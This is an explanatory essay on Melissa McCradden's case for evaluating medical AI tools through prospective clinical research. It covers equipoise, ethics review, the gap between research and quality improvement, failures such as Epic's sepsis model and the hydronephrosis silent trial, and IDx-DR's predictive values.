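# Melissa McCradden's case for testing healthcare AI through clinical research

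## What does McCradden argue, and which ideas from research ethics does it use?

Most medical artificial intelligence (AI) is built by machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in the records or images of past patients and applies them to new ones. Some tools are used to find fractures on X-rays or tumours on MRI scans, and others to estimate which patients are likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Melissa McCradden, a bioethicist, argues that hospitals should test such tools as medicine tests its other interventions, in studies that follow new patients under research ethics oversight, rather than rely on the tools' performance on old data. *There are ethical challenges to integrating AI into healthcare*, an article the science magazine *Cosmos* published after interviewing her, described the goal as evidence on efficacy, safety and fairness equivalent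 to that behind other medical tools.

McCradden holds a doctorate in neuroscience and a master's degree in bioethics. She was a bioethicist at the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto from 2019 to 2024 and also directed its work on AI in medicine from 2022, according to her University of Adelaide staff profile, *APrf Melissa McCradden*. Since 2024 her main posts have been in Adelaide. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) lists her as deputy director of the Australian Institute for Machine Learning and AI director of the Women's and Children's Health Network. She also sits on the SickKids research ethics board, so she works in the system she wants to extend to AI.

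McCradden made the case in September 2020 in a two-page commentary in *Nature Medicine*, "Clinical research underlies ethical integration of healthcare artificial intelligence". Her co-authors were Elizabeth Stephenson, of the SickKids heart centre, and James Anderson, of its bioethics department. The first reporting standards for trials of AI, CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI, appeared that month, and the cardiologist Eric Topol welcomed them in the same issue of the journal. Two longer papers followed. McCradden, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *A Research Ethics Framework for the Clinical Translation of Healthcare Machine Learning*, laid out a three-stage path from stored data to patient care. McCradden, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare*, compared AI tools with drugs and asked what else must be in place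 before either can benefit patients.

### The argument in premises

The numbered version below is a reconstruction from the 2022 and 2023 papers, made without consulting the 2020 commentary itself.

1. An AI tool that changes the care patients receive is a medical intervention.
2. Whether a medical intervention helps patients is an empirical question, and the technical quality of the tool does not answer it.
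3. Medicine answers such questions by prospective research, with protections for the people who take part.
4. AI tools should meet the same standards as other medical interventions.

Therefore, AI tools that change care should be answerable to the same process.

In an invented example, a children's hospital is considering buying software that reads each inpatient's heart rate, breathing and blood results every hour. It messages the nurse in charge when it calculates a high risk that a child will need intensive care within twelve hours. The software never touches a child, but it is an intervention in the argument's sense because it changes which child the nurse sees first, and perhaps who gets antibiotics or a transfer that night. A program that only forecasts the hospital's laundry bill would not count. Some software, such as a program that schedules appointments, would be harder to classify.

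Much of the argument in the 2023 paper rests on a comparison with drugs. A drug may cure, do nothing or kill, depending on the dose, the schedule and the patient, and researchers have to find out which. McCradden and colleagues write that, "like pharmaceuticals, ML [machine learning] models alone do not improve outcomes for patients." They use the term "intervention ensemble" for the tool together with the knowledge, practices and procedures it needs to benefit patients. For the alert, that would include the risk score that triggers a message, the person who receives it and what that person then does. An accurate alert might still help nobody if the nurses already know which children are the sickest.

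The demand for equal standards connects the account of how medicine works to the conclusion about how AI ought to be tested. Without it, someone could accept the rest of the argument and still hold that software deserves a lighter regime because it is easy to change or because it only advises. McCradden and colleagues do not want a heavier regime either. Many critics of medical AI ask that a tool be able to explain its outputs. In the 2023 paper, McCradden and colleagues treat explanations as desirable, but as neither necessary nor sufficient for responsible use, because doctors already rely on treatments that well-designed trials have shown to be beneficial even though nobody knows precisely how they work. Clinicians need to know when a tool works well, when it does not, and how it compares with the alternatives.

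The 2022 framework allows designs ranging from observational studies to controlled trials, so McCradden's conclusion does not require a randomised trial of every tool.

### Testing on past patients and on new ones

The quickest way to examine the alert is retrospective validation, which means testing a model on data collected before the test began. The developers run the software on the records of, say, five years of admissions. They then count how many of the children who went to intensive care it would have flagged, and how many others it would have flagged unnecessarily. This costs little and puts no patient at risk. But no nurse received an alert during those five years, so the records can't show how nurses would have responded. In their October 2026 editorial, *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice*, Deng, Zhou and colleagues observe that many studies end at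 retrospective validation even when their stated aim is to improve care.

In a prospective study, researchers fix the question and the plan before following new patients as they arrive. The hospital could switch the alert on in every ward and compare the numbers of deaths and emergency transfers with the year before. If these numbers dropped, the cause might be a mild winter or a better staffing rota.

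A randomised controlled trial (RCT) addresses that problem by assigning the intervention at random. The hospital, or preferably a group of hospitals, would randomly choose which wards receive the alert and which carry on as before. With enough wards, the two groups should on average differ only in the alert, so a difference in outcomes can be attributed to it. Randomising wards makes more sense here than randomising individual children, because a nurse who learns from the alert while caring for one child will apply the lesson to others on the ward.

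### Equipoise, or when chance may decide

Randomisation needs a moral defence because half the wards go without an alert that might work, while the other half get one that might distract the nurses. Research ethicists usually appeal to equipoise, a state of uncertainty about which of the compared options is better. In *Broadening the Ethical Scope*, a reply to the 2022 framework, Levi, Bernstein and Waeiss (2022) identify equipoise as the framework's moral justification for trials on people. The reference list of *A Research Ethics Framework* includes the 1987 article in which Benjamin Freedman gave the idea its most influential form.

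Writers seem to define equipoise in several different ways, so Dewar, Chevrier and colleagues interviewed clinical researchers, ethics board chairs and philosophers of science about it for *What do we talk about when we talk about “equipoise”?*. Writers disagree about whose uncertainty counts, as the philosopher Alex John London, a co-author of McCradden's 2023 paper, explains in his handbook chapter *Equipoise* (2020). London begins with the law professor Charles Fried, who brought the term into research ethics in 1974 and thought the individual doctor's uncertainty was what counted. On Fried's view, a doctor owes each patient undivided loyalty, so she may leave the choice between two options to chance only when she herself expects the same benefit from both.

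London finds Fried's rule unworkable. Doctors rarely judge two treatments to be as evenly matched as it requires, so few trials could start. Most of those would have to stop once early results favored one treatment. Worse, the trials that the rule does allow are the least useful, because they compare treatments that doctors already have good evidence to think equal.

Freedman looked for uncertainty in the community of experts rather than in the individual doctor. Suppose half the senior doctors at the children's hospital are sure that the alert will catch deteriorating children hours earlier, and the other half are equally sure that it will overwhelm the nurses with false alarms. Nobody is undecided, so on Fried's account a trial would be wrong. But without a trial, each group keeps treating patients in its own way, and a child's care depends on who is on call. Freedman called this kind of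 split clinical equipoise and saw a trial as the way to resolve it.

London keeps the appeal to the expert community but gives it a different moral basis. Fried and Freedman both started from the duties of physicians. But psychologists and economists also run randomised trials, and a risk to a participant is no smaller because the investigator has no medical degree. London starts instead from a duty to treat participants as the moral equals of everyone the research may serve. Researchers may therefore impose only those risks that are necessary to get information the health system needs, and participants who are ill must receive care no worse than what "at least a reasonable minority of experts" would regard as best. This basis is more useful for AI, because the person in charge of testing an alert may well be a data scientist with no patients.

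Equipoise explains why a trial of the alert can be justified even after excellent results on old records, because the doctors can agree about its accuracy and still disagree about what it will do to a busy ward. Equipoise also limits McCradden's argument. Once no reasonable expert doubts that a tool helps, a trial that withholds it from patients is no longer justified, and researchers would have to answer any remaining questions another way.

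### Consent and the research ethics board

Informed consent means that people learn what a study involves, including its risks, and agree to take part. A research ethics board (in the United States, an institutional review board, or IRB) is the committee that reviews research on people. For the alert trial, a board would want to know whether experts really disagree, whether the wards without the alert keep their usual monitoring, and who could stop the study if it went badly.

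The board would also have to decide about consent, which is difficult because a family cannot refuse the way a nurse divides her time across a ward as easily as it can refuse a drug. Holding AI to the standards of clinical research does not always require consent from every patient. HHS, the US Department of Health and Human Services, allows a board to waive consent when the risk is minimal, the waiver does not harm people's rights or welfare, the research would be impracticable without it and, where appropriate, people receive further information afterwards. Boards could reasonably differ on whether an alert about critically ill children poses only minimal risk.

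*Institutional Review Board Approval*, by Rahimzadeh, Jaffe and Spector-Bagdady, explains that in the United States only studies that meet the legal definition of human subjects research need a board's approval, and work on de-identified data does not. The developers of the alert could therefore complete their whole retrospective validation, on records without names, before any board knew about it.

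Levi and colleagues have related reasons to doubt that the existing system will adapt to machine learning as easily as the 2022 framework implies. They say that private money pays for most development of these tools, while only publicly funded research must undergo review. The claim about review is somewhat too strong, since the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has comparable rules, as Rahimzadeh and colleagues note. Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that US regulations tell boards to disregard the long-range effects of applying a study's findings. A board can therefore protect the children in the alert trial but has no mandate to ask whether hospitals will later use the alert to justify employing fewer nurses.

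### When a new tool counts as research

The widest gap comes from the distinction between research and quality improvement, the routine work a hospital does to improve its own care. HHS defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Under this definition, a hospital is not doing research when it introduces a practice to improve care and collects data on it for clinical, practical or administrative purposes. The University of Illinois repeats this rule in its advice to investigators. Federal regulations require neither board review nor consent for such work.

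Canada, where McCradden developed her argument, makes a similar distinction. The *Tri-Council Policy Statement* (2022), the policy of the three federal research agencies (CIHR, NSERC and SSHRC), defines research as an undertaking intended to extend knowledge through disciplined inquiry or systematic investigation. One of its articles, quoted in Queen's University's *Guidelines on QA QI and PE Studies*, excludes quality improvement from that definition when its purpose is exclusively assessment, management or improvement.

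The children's hospital could therefore introduce its alert in two ways. It could say that nobody knows whether the alert helps, switch it on in some wards and measure the results to find out. HHS describes nearly this case, in which an untested intervention is introduced and outcomes are collected as scientific evidence, as an example of quality improvement that may also be research. Or the hospital could accept the vendor's accuracy figures as sufficient proof, install the alert everywhere as an operational change and check each month that nurses are responding to it. That looks much more like another HHS example, in which hospitals adopt a procedure "known to reduce pharmacy prescription error rates" and audit whether staff follow it. Although the children face the same software and the same risks either way, the hospital has to go before a board if it says it doesn't know whether the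 alert helps, but may never have to if it assumes that it does.

IRBs do class some AI projects as quality improvement. The Huntsman Cancer Institute in Utah and the company Flatiron Health evaluated a machine-learning tool that helped staff find patients who might be eligible for a programme of hospital-level, palliative and hospice care at home. *A machine learning framework supporting prospective clinical decisions applied to risk prediction* records that the University of Utah's IRB classed the project as quality improvement, so it needed no IRB oversight. That ruling may well have been right, and a board had at least seen the protocol. McMillan, Tosoni and colleagues (2024), in *The Development and Implementation of a Quality Improvement Review Committee (QIRC)*, report considerable variation in whether and how quality improvement projects get ethical oversight. The University of Illinois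 requires review once an investigator expands a local project into a research study, but by then the tool may have been influencing care for months.

Some software makes the line between treatment and research even harder to draw. In *Should the Use of Adaptive Machine Learning Systems in Medicine be Classified as Research?*, Sparrow, Hatherley and colleagues discuss systems that keep learning from new patients after a hospital adopts them. With these systems, treating a patient and gathering data from that patient are no longer separate activities.

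McCradden's position on the gap in oversight is milder than the slogan "treat AI like a drug" suggests. In their 2022 framework, McCradden and colleagues concede that "many applications of technology in medicine are validated without research ethics oversight". According to Levi and colleagues, McCradden's group does not think this is necessarily a big problem, because the data governance rules in the framework's first stage would cover the early work. Levi and colleagues reply that few institutions yet have such rules as standard practice, which leaves a crucial part of development without scrutiny.

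## Why is accuracy on past data not enough?

The children's hospital's alert could be very accurate on five years of old records and still not help its patients. It can help a child only if new patients resemble the old ones and the model learned to predict the outcome that matters. A nurse also has to take the alert seriously without trusting it blindly, and be able to do something useful in response.

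### New patients and old ones

Distribution shift occurs when the data a model receives in use differ from the data used to build it. McCradden and colleagues list changes in equipment, updates to records software, new practice recommendations, the season and the COVID-19 pandemic among the causes. In *AI as an intervention* (2025), Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues describe a model for predicting obstructive hydronephrosis, a kidney swelling caused by blocked urine, in infants. Its performance deteriorated in a silent trial, in which researchers ran it on live patients without showing its outputs to the people giving care. The new infants differed in age, the proportions of left and right kidneys had changed, and the data came in a different format. Joshi and colleagues think that comparing the two groups beforehand could have saved time, so developers can catch some shifts before running a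 model on live patients.

Developers can also create a mismatch through their choice of test patients. Doctors diagnose structural heart disease with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that costs about twenty times as much as an electrocardiogram (ECG). A model that detected the disease from the ECG alone could find cases that nobody suspects. But developers know who has the disease only among patients who had both tests, and their doctors had a reason to order the scan. Joshi and colleagues point out that results from this group may not carry over to everyone who gets an ECG, because the disease is not equally common in the two groups.

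A good average can also hide poor performance on the patients for whom a finding matters most. McCradden and colleagues describe a chest X-ray model for detecting respiratory conditions that did considerably better on patients already being treated with a chest tube than on untreated patients, whose care a finding could still have changed. In a retrospective test, correct answers count equally for both groups. On a ward, the answers for treated patients would be of little use, because clinicians have already made the diagnosis and started treatment.

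### The label and the disease

A model learns to predict a label, the answer its developers recorded as correct for each past patient. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan evaluated a widely adopted sepsis prediction model built by Epic Systems, whose software 56% of US hospitals and health systems used at the time. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives their explanation of what went wrong. Epic had counted every case that hospitals billed as sepsis, although billing habits vary. It had also dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss.

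The Michigan team used a definition of sepsis closer to that of the US public health authorities and discarded scores that came after a clinician had acted. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it. A coin toss would get 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis (1,709 of 2,552) and sent alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Only 7% of the patients with sepsis were flagged by the model and had not received timely antibiotics from their doctors. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, still cite the model as a high-profile failure.

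Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, did not think Epic had miscalculated. "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis," he said. The Michigan evaluation was itself retrospective, which complicates its use as evidence for McCradden's argument. An independent hospital with a better label exposed the problem using stored data, without a trial, though such data are much less able to show that a good model helps.

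Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, better than the original at every site. With the alert set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The threshold needed to do this ranged from a score of 14 to 37 out of 100, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get a very different number of alerts.

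The label problem also remains. Wong and colleagues could count only patients who eventually received cultures and antibiotics, so a case that nobody treated would not appear as a miss. Measured accuracy depends on the unit of counting, too. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUC of 0.86 for version 2 when each hospital stay counts once, but 0.62 when every prediction counts. Counting every prediction, which is closer to what a nurse would experience, gave roughly 24 false alerts for every true one.

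### Between the alert and the patient

Staff who receive that many false alarms may start to ignore them. Madeleine Clare Elish documented how much Sepsis Watch, another sepsis tool, depended on the nurses whose job was to get care teams to respond to its outputs. McCradden and colleagues use her work to show that the benefit came from the people as well as the software. The model's accuracy on past data would be the same at a hospital without those nurses, so it doesn't measure their contribution.

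Clinicians can also trust a model too much. McCradden and colleagues cite interviews in which clinicians often saw no need to understand how a model reached its predictions, but held inaccurate beliefs about what it could do. At the children's hospital, a nurse who assumes that children without alerts are fine might check less often on a child the model has missed. Her patients could then be worse off than before the hospital bought the software, even if most of its alerts were correct.

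Even a correct finding may not help the patient. Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on scans for radiologists looking for cancer. McCradden and colleagues treat it as the typical case of accuracy without benefit, because it reliably finds abnormalities but many of them are benign, and finding those may only lead to anxiety, further tests and expense. The two mammography reviews they cite date from 2008 and 2009, so they are poor evidence about today's software. But the problem is general. An alert that correctly predicts a child's need for intensive care won't help much if the unit has no free bed.

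### The intervention ensemble

McCradden and colleagues propose evaluating the whole intervention ensemble rather than the model alone. In drug development, exploratory studies first find the conditions in which a drug works, and a confirmatory trial then tests the drug and those conditions together. To adapt this idea to AI, McCradden and colleagues drew six elements from regulatory frameworks, reporting guidelines, and what clinicians had said they needed at the bedside.

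They illustrate these with IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes. A primary care clinic can use it without an eye specialist. In 2018 it became the first AI system the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis on its own.

| Element | What it covers | IDx-DR as of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Use case | How the tool should benefit patients or the health system | Faster referral, in the hope of preventing vision loss; no direct evidence yet |
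| Task and outcome | What the tool does and how its output enters a decision | Detects more-than-mild retinopathy; recommends a specialist or another screening in 12 months |
| Performance thresholds | How good is good enough, compared with the alternatives | Preset targets for accuracy, with specialists' published results for comparison |
| Performance across subpopulations | Whether the tool works for everyone whose care it may influence | No significant differences by race, ethnicity or sex |
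| Use parameters and limitations | The conditions in which the tool works, and where it is likely to fail | Adults without an earlier diagnosis; standard camera; staff with four hours' training |
| Monitoring | How users will notice a decline | Locked algorithm; no published monitoring plan that McCradden and colleagues could find |

The fifth element mattered a good deal. In the trial behind the authorisation, staff could retake photographs, and they used drops to widen the pupils of about a quarter of patients. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) describes using the system without drops in a German diabetes hospital, where staff were not allowed to retake images once they had gone to the software. The system gave no usable result for 320 of 875 patients. These patients were in their sixties on average, compared with a mean age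 of 46 for those with a result.

McCradden and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether using their framework improves anything. So far, it is useful as a list of questions for a hospital to ask before buying an AI system.

### What the IDx-DR figures mean for a patient

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and could fully analyse the results of 819. They compared the software's output with expert grading of more detailed images. Sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the software flagged, was 87%. Specificity, the share of people without it whom the software cleared, was about 90%. Both figures beat the trial's targets of 85% and 82.5%. (McCradden and colleagues give lower targets, 75% and 77.5%, which do not match the trial report.)

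An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% in the laboratory. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the ten-point drop partly to photographs taken by less experienced staff and a less selective group of patients, but also to a stricter reference standard, so some of the drop reflects a change in how sensitivity was measured.

A patient with a positive result wants to know something else, namely how likely she is to have the disease. This is the positive predictive value (PPV), and it depends on prevalence, the share of the tested group that has the disease:

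PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The negative predictive value (NPV) is the probability that a person with a negative result is healthy. In the trial, 198 of the 819 patients had the disease, a prevalence of 24%. The software correctly flagged 173 of them and wrongly flagged 65 healthy people, so the PPV was 173/238, or 73%. It correctly cleared 556 people and missed 25 who had the disease, so the NPV was 556/581, or 96%.

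The researchers had raised that prevalence by enriching the sample to include more cases. Among the 500 analysed patients who were recruited without enrichment, 97 (19%) had the disease. In a clinic with healthier patients, the prevalence could be far lower. The table applies the rounded sensitivity of 87% and specificity of 90% to 10,000 patients at two levels of prevalence.

| | Prevalence 24% | Prevalence 5% |
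|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 2,400 | 500 |
| Correct positives | 2,088 | 435 |
| People without the disease | 7,600 | 9,500 |
| False positives | 760 | 950 |
| PPV | 2,088/2,848 = 73% | 435/1,385 = 31% |
| NPV | 6,840/7,152 = 96% | 8,550/8,615 = 99% |

At 5% prevalence, more than two thirds of the positive results are false, although the software is as sensitive and specific as before. Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in practice when they tested a different program in ten Danish practices for *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*. Specialists found retinopathy in 19 of 336 images, and the program had a specificity of 90.2% and a PPV of 31.1%.

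A PPV of 31% need not disqualify a screening tool. As Abràmoff and colleagues note, a specialist examines everyone the software refers, so a false positive should not lead to unnecessary treatment. But it does use up an appointment, and whether the screening is worthwhile depends on how many specialists there are and how many people would go blind without it.

The trial could not settle that question because it measured whether the software agreed with experts, and nobody followed the patients to see who reached a specialist, received treatment or kept their sight. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, have since tested part of the path from screening to treatment. They randomised 164 young people with diabetes to either an IDx-DR examination during their clinic visit or a referral to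 an eye care provider, with education about why it mattered. All 81 in the AI group completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of the referral group. Of the 25 with an abnormal AI result, 16 saw an eye care provider within six months.

The trial provides real evidence of benefit to the care process, but it did not measure vision. It is also a good illustration of an ensemble. The software made it possible to examine people on the spot instead of sending them elsewhere, and much of the effect probably came from that change.

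### Equal accuracy and equal benefit

Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of sex, race or ethnicity on the software's sensitivity or specificity, but this doesn't establish that every group benefits equally. If the disease affects 24% of one group and 5% of another, then by the calculation above, a positive result would be right 73% of the time in the first group and 31% in the second.

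Accuracy figures also leave out people who never get a usable result. In the trial, Black patients made up 28% of those with fully analysable results and 47% of the 73 without them. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant racial difference between these groups, and in 40 of the 73 cases the experts' grading was missing. Still, a hospital would want to know whether the pattern recurred among its own patients.

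Patients with an abnormal result still need to see an eye care provider. In Wolf and colleagues' trial, the young people who did not do so were more often Black or on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. This group included only nine people, and the difference was not statistically significant. But if a larger study found the same pattern, a test that was equally accurate for all groups would prevent less blindness in those that already have worse access to care.

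McCradden and colleagues also argue that the standard used to measure accuracy may itself be unfair. Suppose a model predicts which children doctors will refer to a specialist, and doctors have been too slow to refer children from poor families. A model that reproduced those decisions perfectly would be equally accurate for rich and poor children, but it would spread the same delays to every hospital that used it. Subgroup accuracy is still worth reporting because it can reveal plain failures. For example, BoneXpert, which estimates the age of children's bones from X-rays, performs well overall but made more errors among girls living in India. But researchers have to compare what happens to patients in different groups to find out whether a tool treats those groups fairly.

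### Does anyone need to know how the model works?

McCradden and colleagues argue that good trials can make up for not knowing why a model produced an output, as they do for drugs whose mechanism is unknown. Many critics would instead want models to explain their outputs so that doctors could reject the bad ones. But an explanation would not be enough on its own. A sepsis alert could show exactly which blood results raised the score, and the nurse would still not know whether acting on such alerts saves lives.

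Defenders of interpretability reply that it should have equal standing with empirical testing. Their favourite example is a classifier that seemed excellent at telling photographs of huskies from photographs of wolves, until researchers found that it was relying on snow in the background. The chest X-ray model had a similar weakness. A simple comparison of patients with and without tubes could expose it without looking inside the model, but somebody has to think of making that comparison. An explanation can suggest where to look before a hospital has spent money on a trial or put patients at risk. That seems a strong reason to want interpretable models during development, but a weaker reason to refuse a tool that has already improved outcomes in well-run trials.

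The defenders' other main argument is about responsibility. Unlike drugs, some AI systems now recommend diagnoses and make decisions that doctors used to make. If a doctor can see that the reasoning behind a recommendation is faulty and follows it anyway, she bears some of the blame for the harm. If she had no way to see the fault, more of the blame seems to fall on the people who built and tested the model. A trial cannot settle how to divide the blame, because even a tool that helps patients on average will sometimes harm a patient.

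## How should an AI tool move from stored data to patient care?

In the 2022 framework by McCradden and colleagues, developers first explore stored data. They then conduct a silent trial, running the model on new patients while hiding its outputs from the people giving care. After that, they study the tool while letting it influence treatment. The stages can apply individually, so a hospital that buys finished software could presumably start with the silent trial. SickKids has adopted this sequence "at scale", according to *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022), whose eight authors include McCradden.

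### Exploring stored data

At the exploratory stage, the children's hospital would have only records. Its developers might find that a rising heart rate together with a certain blood result often came before a transfer to intensive care. McCradden and colleagues call this work "hypothesis-generating", which seems right, because a pattern in past admissions is only a guess about future ones. Nobody's care changes yet. The risk falls on the children whose records the developers use, and sometimes on other people like them. Levi and colleagues, for example, imagine insurers discriminating in coverage decisions by using a model that predicts illness. Under US rules, the developers don't need families' consent if the records are de-identified.

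*Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)* (Eto, Miller and colleagues, 2026) details what a research ethics board should check. Its framework also has three stages, but it does not derive from McCradden's. Eto and colleagues cite the 2022 paper, call the shared structure a coincidence, and trace their own version to guidance on regulating medical devices. McCradden's stages follow the development of a tool, whereas theirs organise the board's review of it. The two frameworks are compatible enough to use together.

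Eto and colleagues want boards to look beyond privacy even at the start, and to ask whether the data are accurate and represent the people the tool is for, and whether the scientific design is sound. Developers should also state what the tool does, for whom, in what setting, and which decisions its outputs must not be used for. The children's hospital might write that its alert tells the nurse in charge which inpatients to check, and that nobody may use it to decide who gets the last intensive care bed. Boards should also stop researchers from claiming at this stage that a tool is useful in practice.

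### Running the model in silence

The alert's silent trial would take place on the hospital's own wards, in what Kwong and colleagues call a "minimal risk environment". If the board accepted that description, it could consider waiving consent. The children would still face a privacy risk, and a clinical risk if the scores influenced their care. Eto and colleagues therefore want the board's approval letter to list the controls that keep the scores out of decisions and medical records. They also ask for usability tests, a plan to look for bias, and a ruling on whether the software counts as a medical device.

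One of their conditions is that software tested alongside normal care should stay separate from live patient data and systems such as the electronic medical record. That would suit a tool that reads a few images, which a researcher can copy to another computer. It could hinder testing of the alert, which needs an hourly supply of heart rates and blood results. Late or missing data are among the problems a silent trial ought to find, and the hospital won't find them if it tests the software on a cleaned copy of the data.

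Hiding the alerts is also uncomfortable. Suppose one flags a girl at noon and she collapses at six. If nobody yet knows whether the alerts are accurate, the researchers have not withheld a proven warning from her. But this defence weakens as correct warnings accumulate. A good protocol would specify in advance who looks at the outputs, how long the alerts stay hidden and what result would end the silent period.

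### The hydronephrosis trial

The kidney model mentioned earlier shows how much a silent trial can uncover. Infants with hydronephrosis typically have an ultrasound every three to six months for several years. Some also have a diuretic renogram, a scan that can involve a radioactive tracer, a needle in a vein and a catheter. Kwong and colleagues wanted a model that could tell from an early ultrasound which kidneys would recover and which would need an operation. With it, doctors might order fewer invasive tests and operate sooner where necessary.

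Their original data contained 1,643 kidney scans from 294 children, with repeat scans of the same kidney counted separately. On a random fifth of these data, the model had an AUC of 0.90. The researchers set the threshold for a positive result aiming to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys, because missing one would be especially harmful.

From August to December 2020, the clinical team treated new patients as usual. A separate research team ran the model on ultrasound images from the same visits, recorded its predictions and later collected the decisions about surgery. The AUC fell to 0.50, and the model classified every kidney as obstructed.

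The team first suspected the changes in the infants' age (35 weeks on average, down from 61) and in the share of obstructed scans that showed right kidneys (42%, up from 36%). But giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney barely helped. The researchers then checked the image files and found that the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Putting the new images through the same preparation did not solve the problem, but saving them as JPEGs and loading them again raised the AUC to 0.85. JPEG compression discards some detail and can leave faint traces in an image, so the model may have learned to depend on something that no doctor would look for.

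| Test | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of the original data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial, original model | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Same scans, with age and side added | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| Same scans, also converted to JPEG | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

The researchers had found the repair by experimenting on the first trial's scans, so a good score on those scans was weak evidence that it worked. They added those scans to the training data and ran a second silent trial on 711 new scans from 202 children. The AUC held up, and a version without age and side did just as well, at 0.92, so the medically plausible explanations for the failure had hardly mattered.

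The final model was still imprecise. Of the 711 scans, 75 showed kidneys that needed surgery. At the reported sensitivity and specificity, the model would flag about 73 of these and about 293 of the other 636, so only one in five flagged scans would be a true positive. It looks more useful for reassurance, since it would correctly clear about 343 scans and miss about two obstructed kidneys.

Kwong and colleagues also compared results by sex, side of the swelling, ultrasound machine and postal code, and concluded that every group would benefit. The data are too limited to support this. The model caught every obstructed kidney among girls, but there were only six such scans. They also reported specificity above 50% in every group, but their figures give 48% for swelling on the left side.

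### What a silent trial cannot show

Even a perfect silent trial would not show whether the model helps infants. The clinical team never saw the predictions, so the trial could not show whether surgeons would have ordered fewer renograms, operated sooner or ignored the software. Joshi and colleagues recommend silent trials for learning how a model performs on new patients, but they think an ideal evaluation would measure safety and the main outcome the tool is meant to improve.

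A silent trial does not correct a doubtful label either. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had an operation to relieve the blockage, and they acknowledge that the decision to operate depends partly on the family's preferences, the surgeon's judgement and the guidelines at the time.

However, hiding the model's outputs from staff makes its accuracy easier to measure. Once nurses act on an alert, they can change the outcome it predicted. If a child gets antibiotics early and never needs intensive care, the alert will look like a false alarm in the records, even if it saved her. A silent trial avoids this problem, so the hospital gets a cleaner comparison between the model's predictions and what happened under ordinary care.

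### How hospitals run silent trials now

There is no standard way to run a silent trial. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* identified 891 articles published from 2015 to 2025, of which 75 met its criteria. The studies varied widely in their terms for this testing, their reasons for doing it and what they reported. Most reported technical measures such as AUC and predictive values. Far fewer described checking the model's outputs, in the setting where it ran, against clinical ground truth, meaning what was actually true of the patient. Researchers need recorded answers to calculate an AUC, but the Epic model showed that these answers can be a poor guide to the disease.

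McCradden co-authored the review, which appeared in *Nature Health*. Lana Tikhomirov, a doctoral student and the review's corresponding author, said in Adelaide University's announcement that some trials used metrics that "weren't clinically useful". The published trials may also make models look more successful than they are. According to Adelaide University's *Project CANAIRI*, McCradden has described the silent trial at SickKids as an "algorithm graveyard". If hospitals mostly publish trials of the models that succeed, readers can learn little from the 75 articles about how often models fail.

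CANAIRI, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials, is McCradden's attempt to set standards. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) presented the project in *Nature Medicine*. Their paper, *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, argues for the value of local evaluation. Its 28 authors include Karandeep Singh, from the team that tested Epic's sepsis model, and Mandy Rickard, who worked on the hydronephrosis trial. The group plans to develop guidance by international consensus.

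CANAIRI's members prefer the term "translational trial" because they want to test more than the model's accuracy. Adelaide University lists human factors, integration with hospital systems, law, economics, environmental effects and public acceptance among the things to examine. For the alert, the hospital might ask nurses to try the message screen in a simulation and work out who would answer alerts at night. The hydronephrosis team did some of this work, designing the interface with clinicians and patient representatives and finding that a prediction took less than a minute. These preparations can show that a tool is unworkable, though nurses may behave differently when they have six sick children to care for.

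McCradden wants to go further and make silent trials "a mandatory part of the process of adopting AI tools in medicine". The hydronephrosis result is a good argument for this, since a file format that worked in one dataset made the model perform badly in the next. But Kwong and colleagues say a silent trial needs enough patients, people with AI expertise, data storage and a clinician who can secure funding. Many small hospitals would struggle to provide all of these.

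Even a large hospital could have too few patients to test the alert well. Suppose the children's hospital admits 5,000 children a year and 2% of them need unplanned intensive care. Six months of silent testing would include about 50 such cases. If the alert caught 45, its estimated sensitivity would be 90%, with a margin of error of roughly eight percentage points. A minority group that accounted for a tenth of the cases would include only five children, far too few to judge whether the alert worked for them.

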